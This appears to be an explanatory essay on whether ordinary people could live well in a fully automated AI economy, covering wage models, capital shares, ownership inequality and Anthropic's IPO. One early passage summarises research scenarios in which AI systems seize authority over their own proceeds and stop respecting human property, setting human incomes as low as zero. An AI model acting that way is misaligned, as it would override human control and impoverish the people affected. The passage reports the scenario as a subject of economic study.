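# Who would live well in a very rich AI economy: narrow ownership, small human shares and competitive pressure

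## The two questions and the economics behind them

Full automation means that machines can do every task in production at a cost no higher than human labour. A fully automated economy might produce a hundred times as much as today's. Robots would build the houses and harvest the crops, and software would design the drugs and manage the firms. Hardly anyone would have a paid job, because employers could get the same work from a machine for less. A few people would own the machines, and nearly everyone else would have nothing to sell that a buyer needed.

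Economists and researchers who study the long-run effects of AI ask two questions about a very rich AI economy. Could it support a small human class, and on what terms? And would competition among firms, states and AI systems drive growth until nothing protects the welfare of ordinary people? An economy a hundred times the size of today's could feed everybody, but they disagree about whether the people or systems in charge would choose to do so, and whether those who did would stay in charge for long.

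### Two meanings of "small class"

A small class may be a few human owners among billions of people without property, in which case humans still own the whole economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Trammell expects that without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when machines took over the work, or to their heirs.

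The phrase may also mean that humanity as a whole owns only a small part of the economy, and that AI systems, or organisations that no human effectively controls, own the rest. A reader who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover, raised this possibility in a comment under Trammell's essay. He argued that a fast transition keeps creating new forms of capital, which AI systems would understand better than human investors do. In his view, the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero as a result, so the heirs of today's rich would lose out too.

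Suppose output per person is a hundred times today's. In one world, people own everything, but the richest 1% take 99% of the income and everyone else divides the rest. In the other, AI-run organisations take 99% of the income and humanity splits the last 1% equally. An ordinary person has almost the same income in both, about today's average. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) makes a similar point with equations in which outsiders own some fraction of a country's capital and AI. Whether those outsiders are foreigners or autonomous AI systems makes no difference to inequality among the country's own people.

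The remedies differ a great deal, though. If 1% of people hold nearly everything, a tax that equalised incomes would make the ordinary person about a hundred times richer. If AI-run organisations hold nearly everything, the same tax on people would raise nothing, because human incomes are already equal, and someone would have to make the organisations pay instead. Reliable human control over AI systems would help enormously in the second case, but in the first it might only make the owners more secure.

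Inequality among people can fall while humanity's position gets worse. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems keep and invest their own proceeds, either because firms under competitive pressure gave them the authority or because they seized it. The AI systems respect human property, and both sides continue to accumulate capital, but the AI side grows faster, so the human share gradually vanishes. Inequality among people rises at first and may then decline, as the human economy stays fairly stagnant beside a booming AI economy. Statistics that cover only the gap between rich and poor people might therefore show an improvement. The framework deliberately leaves people's preferences and the structure of markets open, so it predicts the direction of these changes but not their timing or size. It also depends heavily on the AI systems respecting property. In the paper's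 last scenario, they stop doing so and set human incomes at whatever level they choose, possibly zero.

### How income divides between labour and capital

Capital is everything productive besides labour. Trammell's examples are the chair and scissors in a barber shop and the equipment in a factory. Robots and data centres are also capital. All of an economy's income goes either to people for their work or to owners for the use of their property, so the labour share and the capital share add up to 100%.

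How much narrow ownership of capital affects income inequality depends on capital's share of income. Trammell points out that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, yet this does almost nothing to income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Capital as a whole has historically brought in 20–40% of income in developed countries, and labour the rest. Labour is widely spread because everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it, while a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. A shift in income from labour to capital therefore favours a source of income that many people lack over one that nearly everyone has.

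Some of that movement has already happened in the United States. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share of nonfarm business income going to wages and benefits fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. It reached a record low of 52.8% the next quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Other measures give different levels. Employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and Trammell notes that the capital share is lower in the whole economy than in nonfarm business and has changed less over time.

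These numbers are weak evidence of AI's effects, because most of the fall in the labour share came before today's AI systems existed. On Phillips's chart, the share has stayed mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. It is still a little over half, and for it to fall to zero, the way capital and labour work together would have to change.

### Hammers and hands

A carpenter gets a lot out of a first hammer and very little out of a third. If owners keep buying hammers while the number of carpenters stays the same, each hammer earns less and each carpenter earns more. Economists call capital and labor gross complements when adding capital to a fixed amount of labor lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes when it raises that share.

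Suppose 100 machines earn $10 each and the workers earn $2,000 between them, so capital's share of income is a third. Now suppose the number of machines doubles. If they need workers to run them, each machine might earn only $4, which gives the owners $800 in all, while wages rise to perhaps $2,800. Capital's share falls to 22%. If instead the new machines can do the workers' jobs without help, each machine can still earn $10. The owners then get $2,000 in all, the workers still get $2,000, and capital's share rises to half. Another doubling on the same terms raises it to two thirds, and further doublings would keep raising it.

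Trammell illustrates the first case with a desert where a small group owns all the oases and can charge a high price for water. Each owner gains by digging one more well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price collapses. The group then earns less than it did at the start, and the rest of society benefits. On this view, the accumulation of capital by the rich has corrected itself in the same way for most of modern history, by raising wages.

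Thomas Piketty took the opposite view in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, arguing that capital has been a good substitute for labour for centuries, but most of the evidence is against him. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. He adds that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Piketty's evidence was that the capital stock and the capital share dipped together in mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, which should not happen if capital and labour are complements. But those governments were regulating capital unusually heavily at the time, and one reanalysis that left out housing found that the stock and the share moved in opposite directions.

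Unlike a hammer, a machine that can do everything a worker can do doesn't need a worker to use it. Trammell argues that once such machines are cheap, capital and labour become gross substitutes and the old correction stops working. The outcome depends almost entirely on how complete the substitution is. If even a few essential tasks still need a person, spending shifts towards those tasks as everything else gets cheap, and labour's share could rise. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, too, the labour share settles well above zero in the long run with partial automation and goes to zero with full automation.

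### Machines that build machines

The same change would affect growth. Today, if capital earns a third of income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Growth that comes only from adding machines therefore eventually stops. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts that productivity growth at around 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

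Remove the need for workers and the simplest possible model takes over:

Y = AK

Y is output per year, K is the stock of machines, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, however many there are already. If owners reinvest a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at rate sA − d. With A = 0.5, s = 0.4 and d = 0.1, that is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.10, or 10% a year.

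At 10% a year, output grows a hundredfold in 48 years, compared with about 233 years at the historical 2%. If better engineering raised A from 0.5 to 1, growth would be 30% a year and the hundredfold economy would arrive in under 18 years. If A kept rising, the growth rate would too; Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Growth also increases with the reinvested fraction s, so an owner who spends less on people and more on machines grows faster than competitors who don't.

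Keeping workers in the model doesn't change the result much. Trammell and Korinek write output as AK + BL, where L is the number of workers and B is what each of them produces. Suppose workers first earn 60 out of a total of 100. If B and L stay fixed, workers still earn 60 when output reaches 10,000, or 0.6% of the total. This case is extreme because it treats machines and people as perfect substitutes. In other versions, wages rise steeply or fall, even below the subsistence wage.

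Trammell and Korinek account for the planet's limits by including a fixed resource, called land for short, that earns 5% of income. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technical progress multiplied by 1/(1 − capital's share of income). Full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 20, so technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of 20% instead of 1.5%. Finite land slows growth but still leaves it more than ten times as fast as before automation. A resource that nothing could replace would eventually halt growth, and its owners would receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think this is far off, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income today and humanity uses energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

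In nearly all of these models, fast growth comes with a collapsing labour share. Trammell and Korinek construct an exception in which machines can build more machines unaided, but making consumer goods still requires both machines and people. For those goods, machines and people are exactly on the border between complements and substitutes, so labour's share stays constant as machines accumulate and consumption grows rapidly. Trammell and Korinek set this result aside because it holds only on that exact border.

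### Absolute income, relative income and power

The workers who went from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 10,000 have lost no absolute income, meaning what a person can buy. Their relative income, meaning their share of the total, has fallen by 99%. If they had ended with 600, they would be ten times richer but still hold only 6% of the total. People who argue about an automated future often use different measures without noticing. One side says that everyone could be rich, the other says that almost everyone would own almost nothing, and both can be right.

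Absolute income matters for goods like food and medicine, while relative income matters for things that nobody can make more of. Trammell imagines quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, and a family ten times richer than families are today could not outbid them.

Power over decisions is also a separate matter, since a person with no property may have a vote and a rich person may have no say over the laws that protect their wealth. Some economists have argued that democracy spread because industry needed masses of workers who could organise, which suggests that people would lose political power once their labour was no longer needed. Trammell replies that power can also come from the capacity to destroy, and that a society could deliberately keep power widely spread. His critic from *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that states depend on people as officials,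 as soldiers and as potential rebels, and that machines would weaken all of these forms of dependence at about the same time as they took over the work. Neither is making a claim about living standards, and a population could be comfortable for generations with no influence over whether that continued.

### Full automation is an assumption

The models above show what would follow from full automation, which they assume rather than predict. Trammell explicitly accepts it as a premise, in a fairly weak form that allows for people still paying to watch human athletes or musicians, as long as they don't shift most of their spending to human-made things as machine-made ones become plentiful. Trammell and Korinek give an argument for expecting full automation eventually, though not by any particular date. If a machine that can do all work is possible at any price, they reason, rising wages will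 one day make it worth building.

By late 2026 AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own and were quickly mastering researchers' tests, but full automation had not happened, as Growiec and colleagues state. Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026) that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. American output per hour had grown at about its usual pace over the previous year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

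Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth.

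## Whether wages could still support people

Most people pay for food and housing out of their wages, and the worry about a rich automated economy starts from the premise that they no longer could. A labour share close to zero wouldn't prove this, because workers can keep their absolute income while their share shrinks. The premise depends on how high wages would be, and economists who model full automation disagree widely about that.

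### When workers stop being scarce

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as many small tasks, some of which take a machine far more computing power than others. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task a person can. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of any one of them holds back the rest.

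In a simple example, an economy has 100 tasks, 1,000 machines and 100 workers, and a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets 20 machines, while each of the other 50 gets two workers. Workers are scarce, so employers pay a lot for them. When machines can do 90 tasks, there are about 11 machines on each, and ten workers on each of the last ten tasks. Once machines can do one more task, there are too many workers for the tasks that remain, so some of them have to compete with machines, and from then on a worker earns the same as a machine.

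Workers therefore stop being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. Here that is 1,000/1,100, or 91%. Wages start to fall somewhat earlier. Automating another task raises output by replacing scarce workers with plentiful machines, which raises wages. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages, and this effect grows as the tasks run out. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, also with ten machines per worker, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

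Building more machines moves the threshold further away, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at about 2% a year and wages keep pace. If they take over every task within 20 years, growth reaches 18% a year, but wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years end. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of very hard tasks. Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

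With the numbers used in these simulations, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of almost two thirds. A worker with no machines would also earn 0.5 in this model. If nothing else changes, the wage then stays there while output keeps growing.

### What it would cost to replace a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more reassuring result. He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, feeding people or doing science. Other work is "supplementary", and the economy could grow forever with the same number of potters, hotel staff or, he suggests, academic economists. Computing power eventually goes into all bottleneck work, because relying on a fixed number of people would limit growth. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

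At that point, a worker is worth the computing power that hiring them saves. Suppose the computing power needed to replace a bookkeeper could otherwise produce $30 of output an hour. No employer would pay the bookkeeper more than $30, because a machine would be cheaper, and competition between employers would keep the wage at about $30 however rich the economy becomes. Supplementary jobs stay unautomated because the people in them earn even less than it would cost to replace them.

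Labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Even at the higher figure for the brain, all human brains together would supply about one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

Average wages nevertheless end up higher than in the world before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines some workers setting up a zone without AGI and producing as much as they did before. If wages outside had fallen below that amount, moving people into the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so average wages can't have fallen that far.

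The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone that also needed land or energy would have to bid against the AGI economy for them. Restrepo expects this to do limited harm, because AGI would also help expand the supply of such inputs. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, though that would be little help to a worker who owns no land.

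His starting point also explains much of the difference from Korinek and Suh. Before AGI, Restrepo's model has no computing power, and it never includes any other machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers start out with plenty of equipment, which accounts for nearly two thirds of their wage. In both models, workers end up no poorer than people with no machines would be. Today's workers have tractors, lorries and power tools, so they could lose a great deal before reaching that point.

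Average wages can also rise while many people's wages fall. Restrepo finds that when computing power limits automation, total wages rise smoothly, although a particular skill may lose value for a while. When the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages change suddenly. People who do work that machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, but they lose it as soon as machines can do the last of their tasks.

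### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, is more pessimistic. He starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A L^a K^b

L is labour, including AI systems that can do a worker's job as well as a person can. K is other capital, such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is aA L^(a−1) K^b. If technology doesn't change, the wage is therefore proportional to L^(a−1) K^b.

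If a = 2/3 and AI multiplies effective labour by 100 while capital K stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 100^(−1/3), so it falls to about 22% of its old level. Each factory and railway then has far more workers, human and artificial, so one more worker adds little. Barnett thinks something like this could happen quickly, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

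If K also rises a hundredfold and a + b = 1, the two effects cancel and the wage doesn't change. But production also uses inputs that can't grow, such as land, so a + b might be 0.95. The wage would then fall to 100^(−0.05), or about 79%, of its original level.

Better technology can reverse these falls. To restore the wage, A would have to rise 4.6-fold in the first case but only 26% in the last. At 1% a year, the 26% rise would take about 23 years. If labour and capital both grow at 30% a year and a + b = 0.95, technical progress of about 1.3% a year is enough to hold the wage steady.

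Barnett accepts that progress may keep wages up for many years, but he argues that it can't continue forever. Even 1% annual growth in A would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, the fixed resource pushes wages down, though this may happen very slowly. With a + b = 0.95, growth of 30% a year and no technical progress, the wage would take about 175 years to fall to a tenth of its starting level. A crash within a few decades would therefore have to come mainly from factories and other equipment failing to keep up with AI, or from land's share being much larger than 5%.

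Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting labor shortage pushed wages back up. AI systems that do the same work would remove this floor. They need energy rather than food, and if they can work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, wages can fall below subsistence and stay there.

Food could also become more expensive in the meantime. In the formula with land, the amount of land that an hour's wage can rent depends only on the ratio of land to labour. A hundredfold rise in effective labour cuts that amount to a hundredth, and raising A does not change this. Whether workers could still afford to eat would then depend on how much land it took to feed them.

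Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He says these are guesses, and they don't come from the model. They cover only wages, and he is broadly optimistic about living standards because people could live on investments, government support or charity.

### Comparative advantage

One common reply is that people could have well-paid jobs even if machines were better at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer specialises in the work for which it gives up the least. What a producer gives up is the most valuable other thing it could have done with the same resources. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that people stay in work because they are short of time while AI is short of computing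 power.

Suppose an hour on a computing cluster can produce either $1,000 worth of drug design or as much bookkeeping as a person does in 20 hours. Replacing one hour of a person's bookkeeping then costs $50 in lost drug design. A bookkeeper who charges $40 an hour gets the job, although the cluster is 20 times as fast. Cheaper chips don't change this by themselves, because the $50 comes from the value of the drug design. But if owners build so many clusters that the best remaining use of one is worth only $20 an hour, the bookkeeper can charge no more than $1 an hour.

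Comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a living wage. Barnett makes this objection, and *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there would be or who would get the gains. In a 2026 repost of his essay, Smith stressed that he had only ever said plentiful, high-paying jobs were possible.

Trade between two countries is also a poor guide to wages in such an economy. Restrepo argues that if only people did some bottleneck task, the output of everything else would grow while theirs stayed the same. The economy would have to use computing power for that task too, and its cost would limit what people could charge for the work.

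Smith accepts that the reply is weakest when machines need the same scarce inputs as people. Suppose a plot of land could either feed one bookkeeper or power machines that do the work of 20. The machines' owner could pay up to 20 bookkeepers' wages in rent. The bookkeeper would still have a comparative advantage in something, but would be outbid for the land and unable to afford food.

### Work that stays human

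Customers might also prefer human workers for some jobs simply because they are human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, workers stay scarce and wages keep growing even after machines can do all work. The demand wouldn't have to be a large share of the economy. If output grew a hundredfold and people spent 1% of it on human work, that spending would equal all of today's output, which is more than all workers earn now.

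The demand would have to last, though, and Korinek and Suh mention two reasons it might not. AI judges could become so much fairer than human ones that it would be hard to justify leaving verdicts to people, and robots could become hard to tell apart from people. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his model, enough computing power can make up for the absence of a person in any job. That seems right for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but not for a concert-goer who wants to hear a human singer. No amount of computing power would cap that singer's wage.

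A government could also protect human jobs by law. In Korinek and Suh's model, slowing automation by the right amount makes wages grow steadily instead of collapsing. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the country gives up almost everything that full automation would have produced.

Some tasks might remain too hard for machines. If there are always enough of these, wages can rise forever. A fixed resource prevents this, because it makes further investment in machines less and less worthwhile. When Korinek and Suh add one that earns 10% of income to their slowest simulation, wages peak after about ten years and workers stop being scarce after 25. Automated research could raise wages again, even after a collapse, because a worker who earns the same as a machine earns more whenever better technology makes machines more productive. Korinek and Suh consider both effects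 likely but don't put them in the same model.

Even lasting bottlenecks might help only a few people. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group who can do the hardest remaining tasks earn more and more, while everyone else is paid only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

### What American data show so far

American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, a low share by historical standards. The share peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and had fallen to 51.9% by 2024. International Business Times describes 2026 as on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share was also below half in 1929 itself, at 49.5%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*.

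In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve used a different measure and dated the start of the decline in labour's share to 2001, long before today's AI. The share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War.

Total pay has risen even though labour's share of income has fallen. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, calculates that total wages and salaries rose by 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, though part of that rise came from inflation and a larger workforce. Rental income, which includes the rent homeowners would receive if they let out their own homes, rose by 92%. Some of the share that labour lost therefore went to ordinary homeowners.

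### A smaller share of a larger economy

Labour's share of income could fall sharply while workers' total income barely changes. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share falls from 60% to 45.2%. If GDP without AI is set at 100, workers as a whole earn 45.2% of 132.4, which is just under 60 and almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Practically all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

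*AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) used the model's code to extend the scenarios to ten years and found that labour as a whole would need compensation only in the modest scenario.

The result depends heavily on how quickly owners can add capital. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI. If the supply of capital responds much less, the average wage is 9.2% lower, and if it responds without limit, the wage is 30.1% higher. Korinek and Suh's simulations also depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. Korinek and colleagues don't attach probabilities to any of their scenarios.

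The total also hides very different fortunes:

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Cognitive occupations | All other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | managers, professionals, sales and office staff | electricians, construction workers |
| Wage, compared with no AI | 11.5% lower | 33.6% higher |

Cognitive occupations also have 21.5% fewer jobs than in mid-2026, so their total pay is 31% below what it would have been without AI. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%. If wages adjusted freely, almost all of these workers would have jobs, but their wages would be 42% lower.

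Tabarrok considers this picture too pessimistic, partly because the workforce can shift without anybody losing a job, as accountants retire and young people go into nursing instead of accounting. He concedes that this won't do much by 2030. The model can't show how individuals would fare, since it gives everyone in a group the same wage. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary of the scenarios, lists this limitation among outside economists' criticisms. Some of them also thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

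The electricians and construction workers do well because AI makes the rest of the economy more productive but can't do their jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Robots that could wire a house would end the scarcity that raises an electrician's pay in the model.

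## How ownership of the machines could narrow to a few

If robots could also do the electricians' work, what people could buy would depend mostly on what they owned. Ownership of capital is already far more unequal than pay. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that ownership would keep growing more unequal after full automation unless governments taxed capital heavily or some disaster broke up the great fortunes.

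### Why Piketty could be right about the future

Piketty observed that rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people do and tend to earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the American universities with the largest endowments earned the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to better money managers and a wider choice of investments. The rich therefore own a slightly larger share of all capital each year. Piketty concluded that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it.

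Trammell accepts both observations but thinks the conclusion was wrong for the past, because the capital that the rich accumulated raised wages. He argues that if machines had always been able to replace workers, each improvement in machines would have permanently raised the growth rate, as in the Y = AK model. Instead, the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

The direction of invention also suggests that labour has been the bottleneck. If a country had 1,000 robots and 100 workers equally good at the same job, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Inventors would then work mainly on getting more out of machines, but in practice they have mostly tried to save labour.

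Full automation would remove that bottleneck, so the rich could go on accumulating capital without raising anyone's pay.

### How unequal capital already is

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. To calculate it, they take the average gap between all pairs of people and divide it by twice the average amount. If some fraction of people have nothing and the rest have equal amounts, the Gini coefficient equals the fraction with nothing. For example, a country where three quarters of the people own nothing and the other quarter share everything equally has a Gini of 0.75.

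Trammell gives American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no stock at all in 2022. The bottom half of households hold less than 3% of wealth and the top tenth hold 59%, according to a speech published by the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements. Public stock is more unequal still:

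| American households, by wealth | Part of households' public stock, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell expects it to go higher because people own different mixes. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house isn't used to make robots or computers, and it would keep providing the same shelter while company profits multiplied.

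Models of partial automation already show some of this narrowing. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, find that automation increases inequality by raising the returns on wealth, and that incomes at the bottom can stagnate. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, adapt that model to AI in the United Kingdom. They class about 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income as highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th. In their main simulation, AI replaces well-paid work, which lowers the Gini coefficient for wages by 1.73 points on a 100-point scale. The coefficient for wealth rises by 7.18 points because well-paid workers also own most of the assets whose returns go up.

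Rockall and colleagues assume that AI takes over about as many tasks as earlier automation did, so we can't use their numbers to judge how unequal a fully automated economy would be. But they do show that a narrowing gap in pay doesn't mean the gap in wealth is narrowing too.

### Four conditions for a stable gap

After full automation, Trammell argues, inequality would stop growing if four conditions held:

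1. everyone pays the same tax rate;
2. nobody has sudden gains or losses of wealth;
3. everyone saves the same fraction of income;
4. everyone earns the same return.

All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, so a family ten times as rich as its neighbour would stay ten times as rich. Trammell suggests that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

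He expects the conditions on saving and returns to fail. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and live entirely off their investments. One saves 90% of its returns and the other saves 70%. At a return of 5% a year, their fortunes grow by 4.5% and 3.5%, and after 50 years the first family is about 1.6 times as rich as the second. At a return of 20%, their fortunes grow by 18% and 14%, and the first family is about 5.6 times as rich after 50 years and 31 times as rich after a century. The families save the same shares of their returns in both cases, but the gap between them widens faster in a faster-growing economy.

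Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both families save 90% but one earns 22% and the other 20%, the first is about twice as rich after 50 years.

In the 20% example, the less thrifty family's fortune still grows about 700-fold in those 50 years. That family also spends more than the thriftier one for the first 32 years, because it spends 30% of its returns instead of 10%. In *Dos Capital* (2026), a long reply to the essay, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes Tom Holden's objection that inequality matters in consumption but not in wealth. By Holden's measure, the thriftier family would count as the poorer one for those 32 years, even though it ends up far richer. But wealth can bring influence long before its owner spends it, so measuring only consumption would miss part of what worries people about inequality.

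### Would returns stay high?

The gap opens quickly only if returns stay high no matter how much capital people accumulate. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts they would. He agrees that making it easier to replace workers with machines could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but argues that the share could reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for workers in every task or capital grew without limit.

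For capital to grow without limit, one more machine must always earn enough for someone to buy it. Albrecht thinks savers want perhaps 3–5% a year for postponing their spending. They also have to cover the machine's loss of value, which could be 30% a year for advanced AI hardware, because next year's model makes this year's obsolete. If savers want 3%, the machine must therefore return 33% a year. If the return ever fell below this level, investment would only replace old machines, the capital stock would stop growing, and labour would keep some part of income.

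Albrecht is right that a rising capital share need not reach 100%, but his 33% figure overstates the obstacle that obsolescence poses. A chip that loses value because a better one has come out still does as many calculations as before, and its owner can spend the next dollar on the better one. Total computing power can therefore grow quickly while every chip loses value. If progress slowed, chips would also hold their value longer, and investors would accept a lower return.

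He also assumes in his model that savers are equally patient. Suppose some families will save for a return of 3% and others want 5%. Once the return falls below 5%, the second group stops saving and may start to sell, while the first group keeps buying. The most patient families could end up with nearly all the capital even though the total had stopped growing. Albrecht's objection is therefore some reason to hope that workers would keep a wage, but it doesn't show that ownership would stay widely spread.

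### Whether the best investments stay private

Rich investors can earn higher returns partly because some investments have fixed costs, such as the cost of studying a company properly, that are trivial for a billion-dollar fund but prohibitive for someone with $1,000. Young firms also do much of their growing before they sell shares to the public, so the gains from that growth go mainly to founders, early employees and private investors. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time he wrote. He expects the trend to continue as more of a company's value lies in secret technology, which small investors can't assess.

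Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, is a test case. Its shares had no public market before its offering in November 2026, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The earliest valuations used here come from Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024). The March 2025 figure comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026), and the May and November 2026 figures come from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

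| Date | Event | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Private funding | $4 billion |
| March 2024 | Private funding | $18 billion |
| March 2025 | Private funding | $61.5 billion |
| May 2026 | Private funding | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Public offering at $83 a share | about $1.5 trillion |
| By early December 2026 | Highest share price, $123.20 | about $2.2 trillion |

The last value is the $1.5 trillion scaled up in line with the share price reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). The company's value multiplied by about 375 between May 2023 and the offering, and by at most another 1.5 afterwards. In dollars, though, about a third of the rise to $2.2 trillion came after the offering.

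Investors' gains were smaller than the rise in Anthropic's value because the company kept issuing new shares to raise money. Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, reports that those who bought in March 2025 had made about 15 times their money by the offering 20 months later.

Most small investors couldn't buy at the offering price of $83. Trading opened at $111.50 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Someone who invested $1,000 at that price had less than $750 a week later and about $1,100 at the peak. The first-day jump mostly benefited those who had received shares at the offering price. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, estimated that Anthropic gave up roughly $20 billion, a record, by not charging more (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*).

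All this fits Trammell's claim well, but Anthropic is one of the most successful companies in history, and a fair test would include the private companies that failed. Part of the gain made by the investors of March 2025 was a reward for risk, since Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and might have failed. Most professional investors missed out too, so being a private investor was evidently not enough. Terrats names only four venture capital firms with stakes worth more than ten times what they had paid. He also reports that funds of $500 million or more made up 6% of the American venture funds that closed in the first nine months of 2026 but raised 78% of the money.

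Anyone with a brokerage account could also have invested indirectly by buying shares in Amazon or Google's parent company. Amazon and Google together owned stakes worth about $316 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But few people own much stock of any kind. If American households held all the shares in those two companies, in the same proportions as other public stock, the richest 1% would indirectly own about $171 billion of those stakes and the poorer half about $3 billion. Listing every AI company on the stock exchange would therefore do little for people who have nothing to invest.

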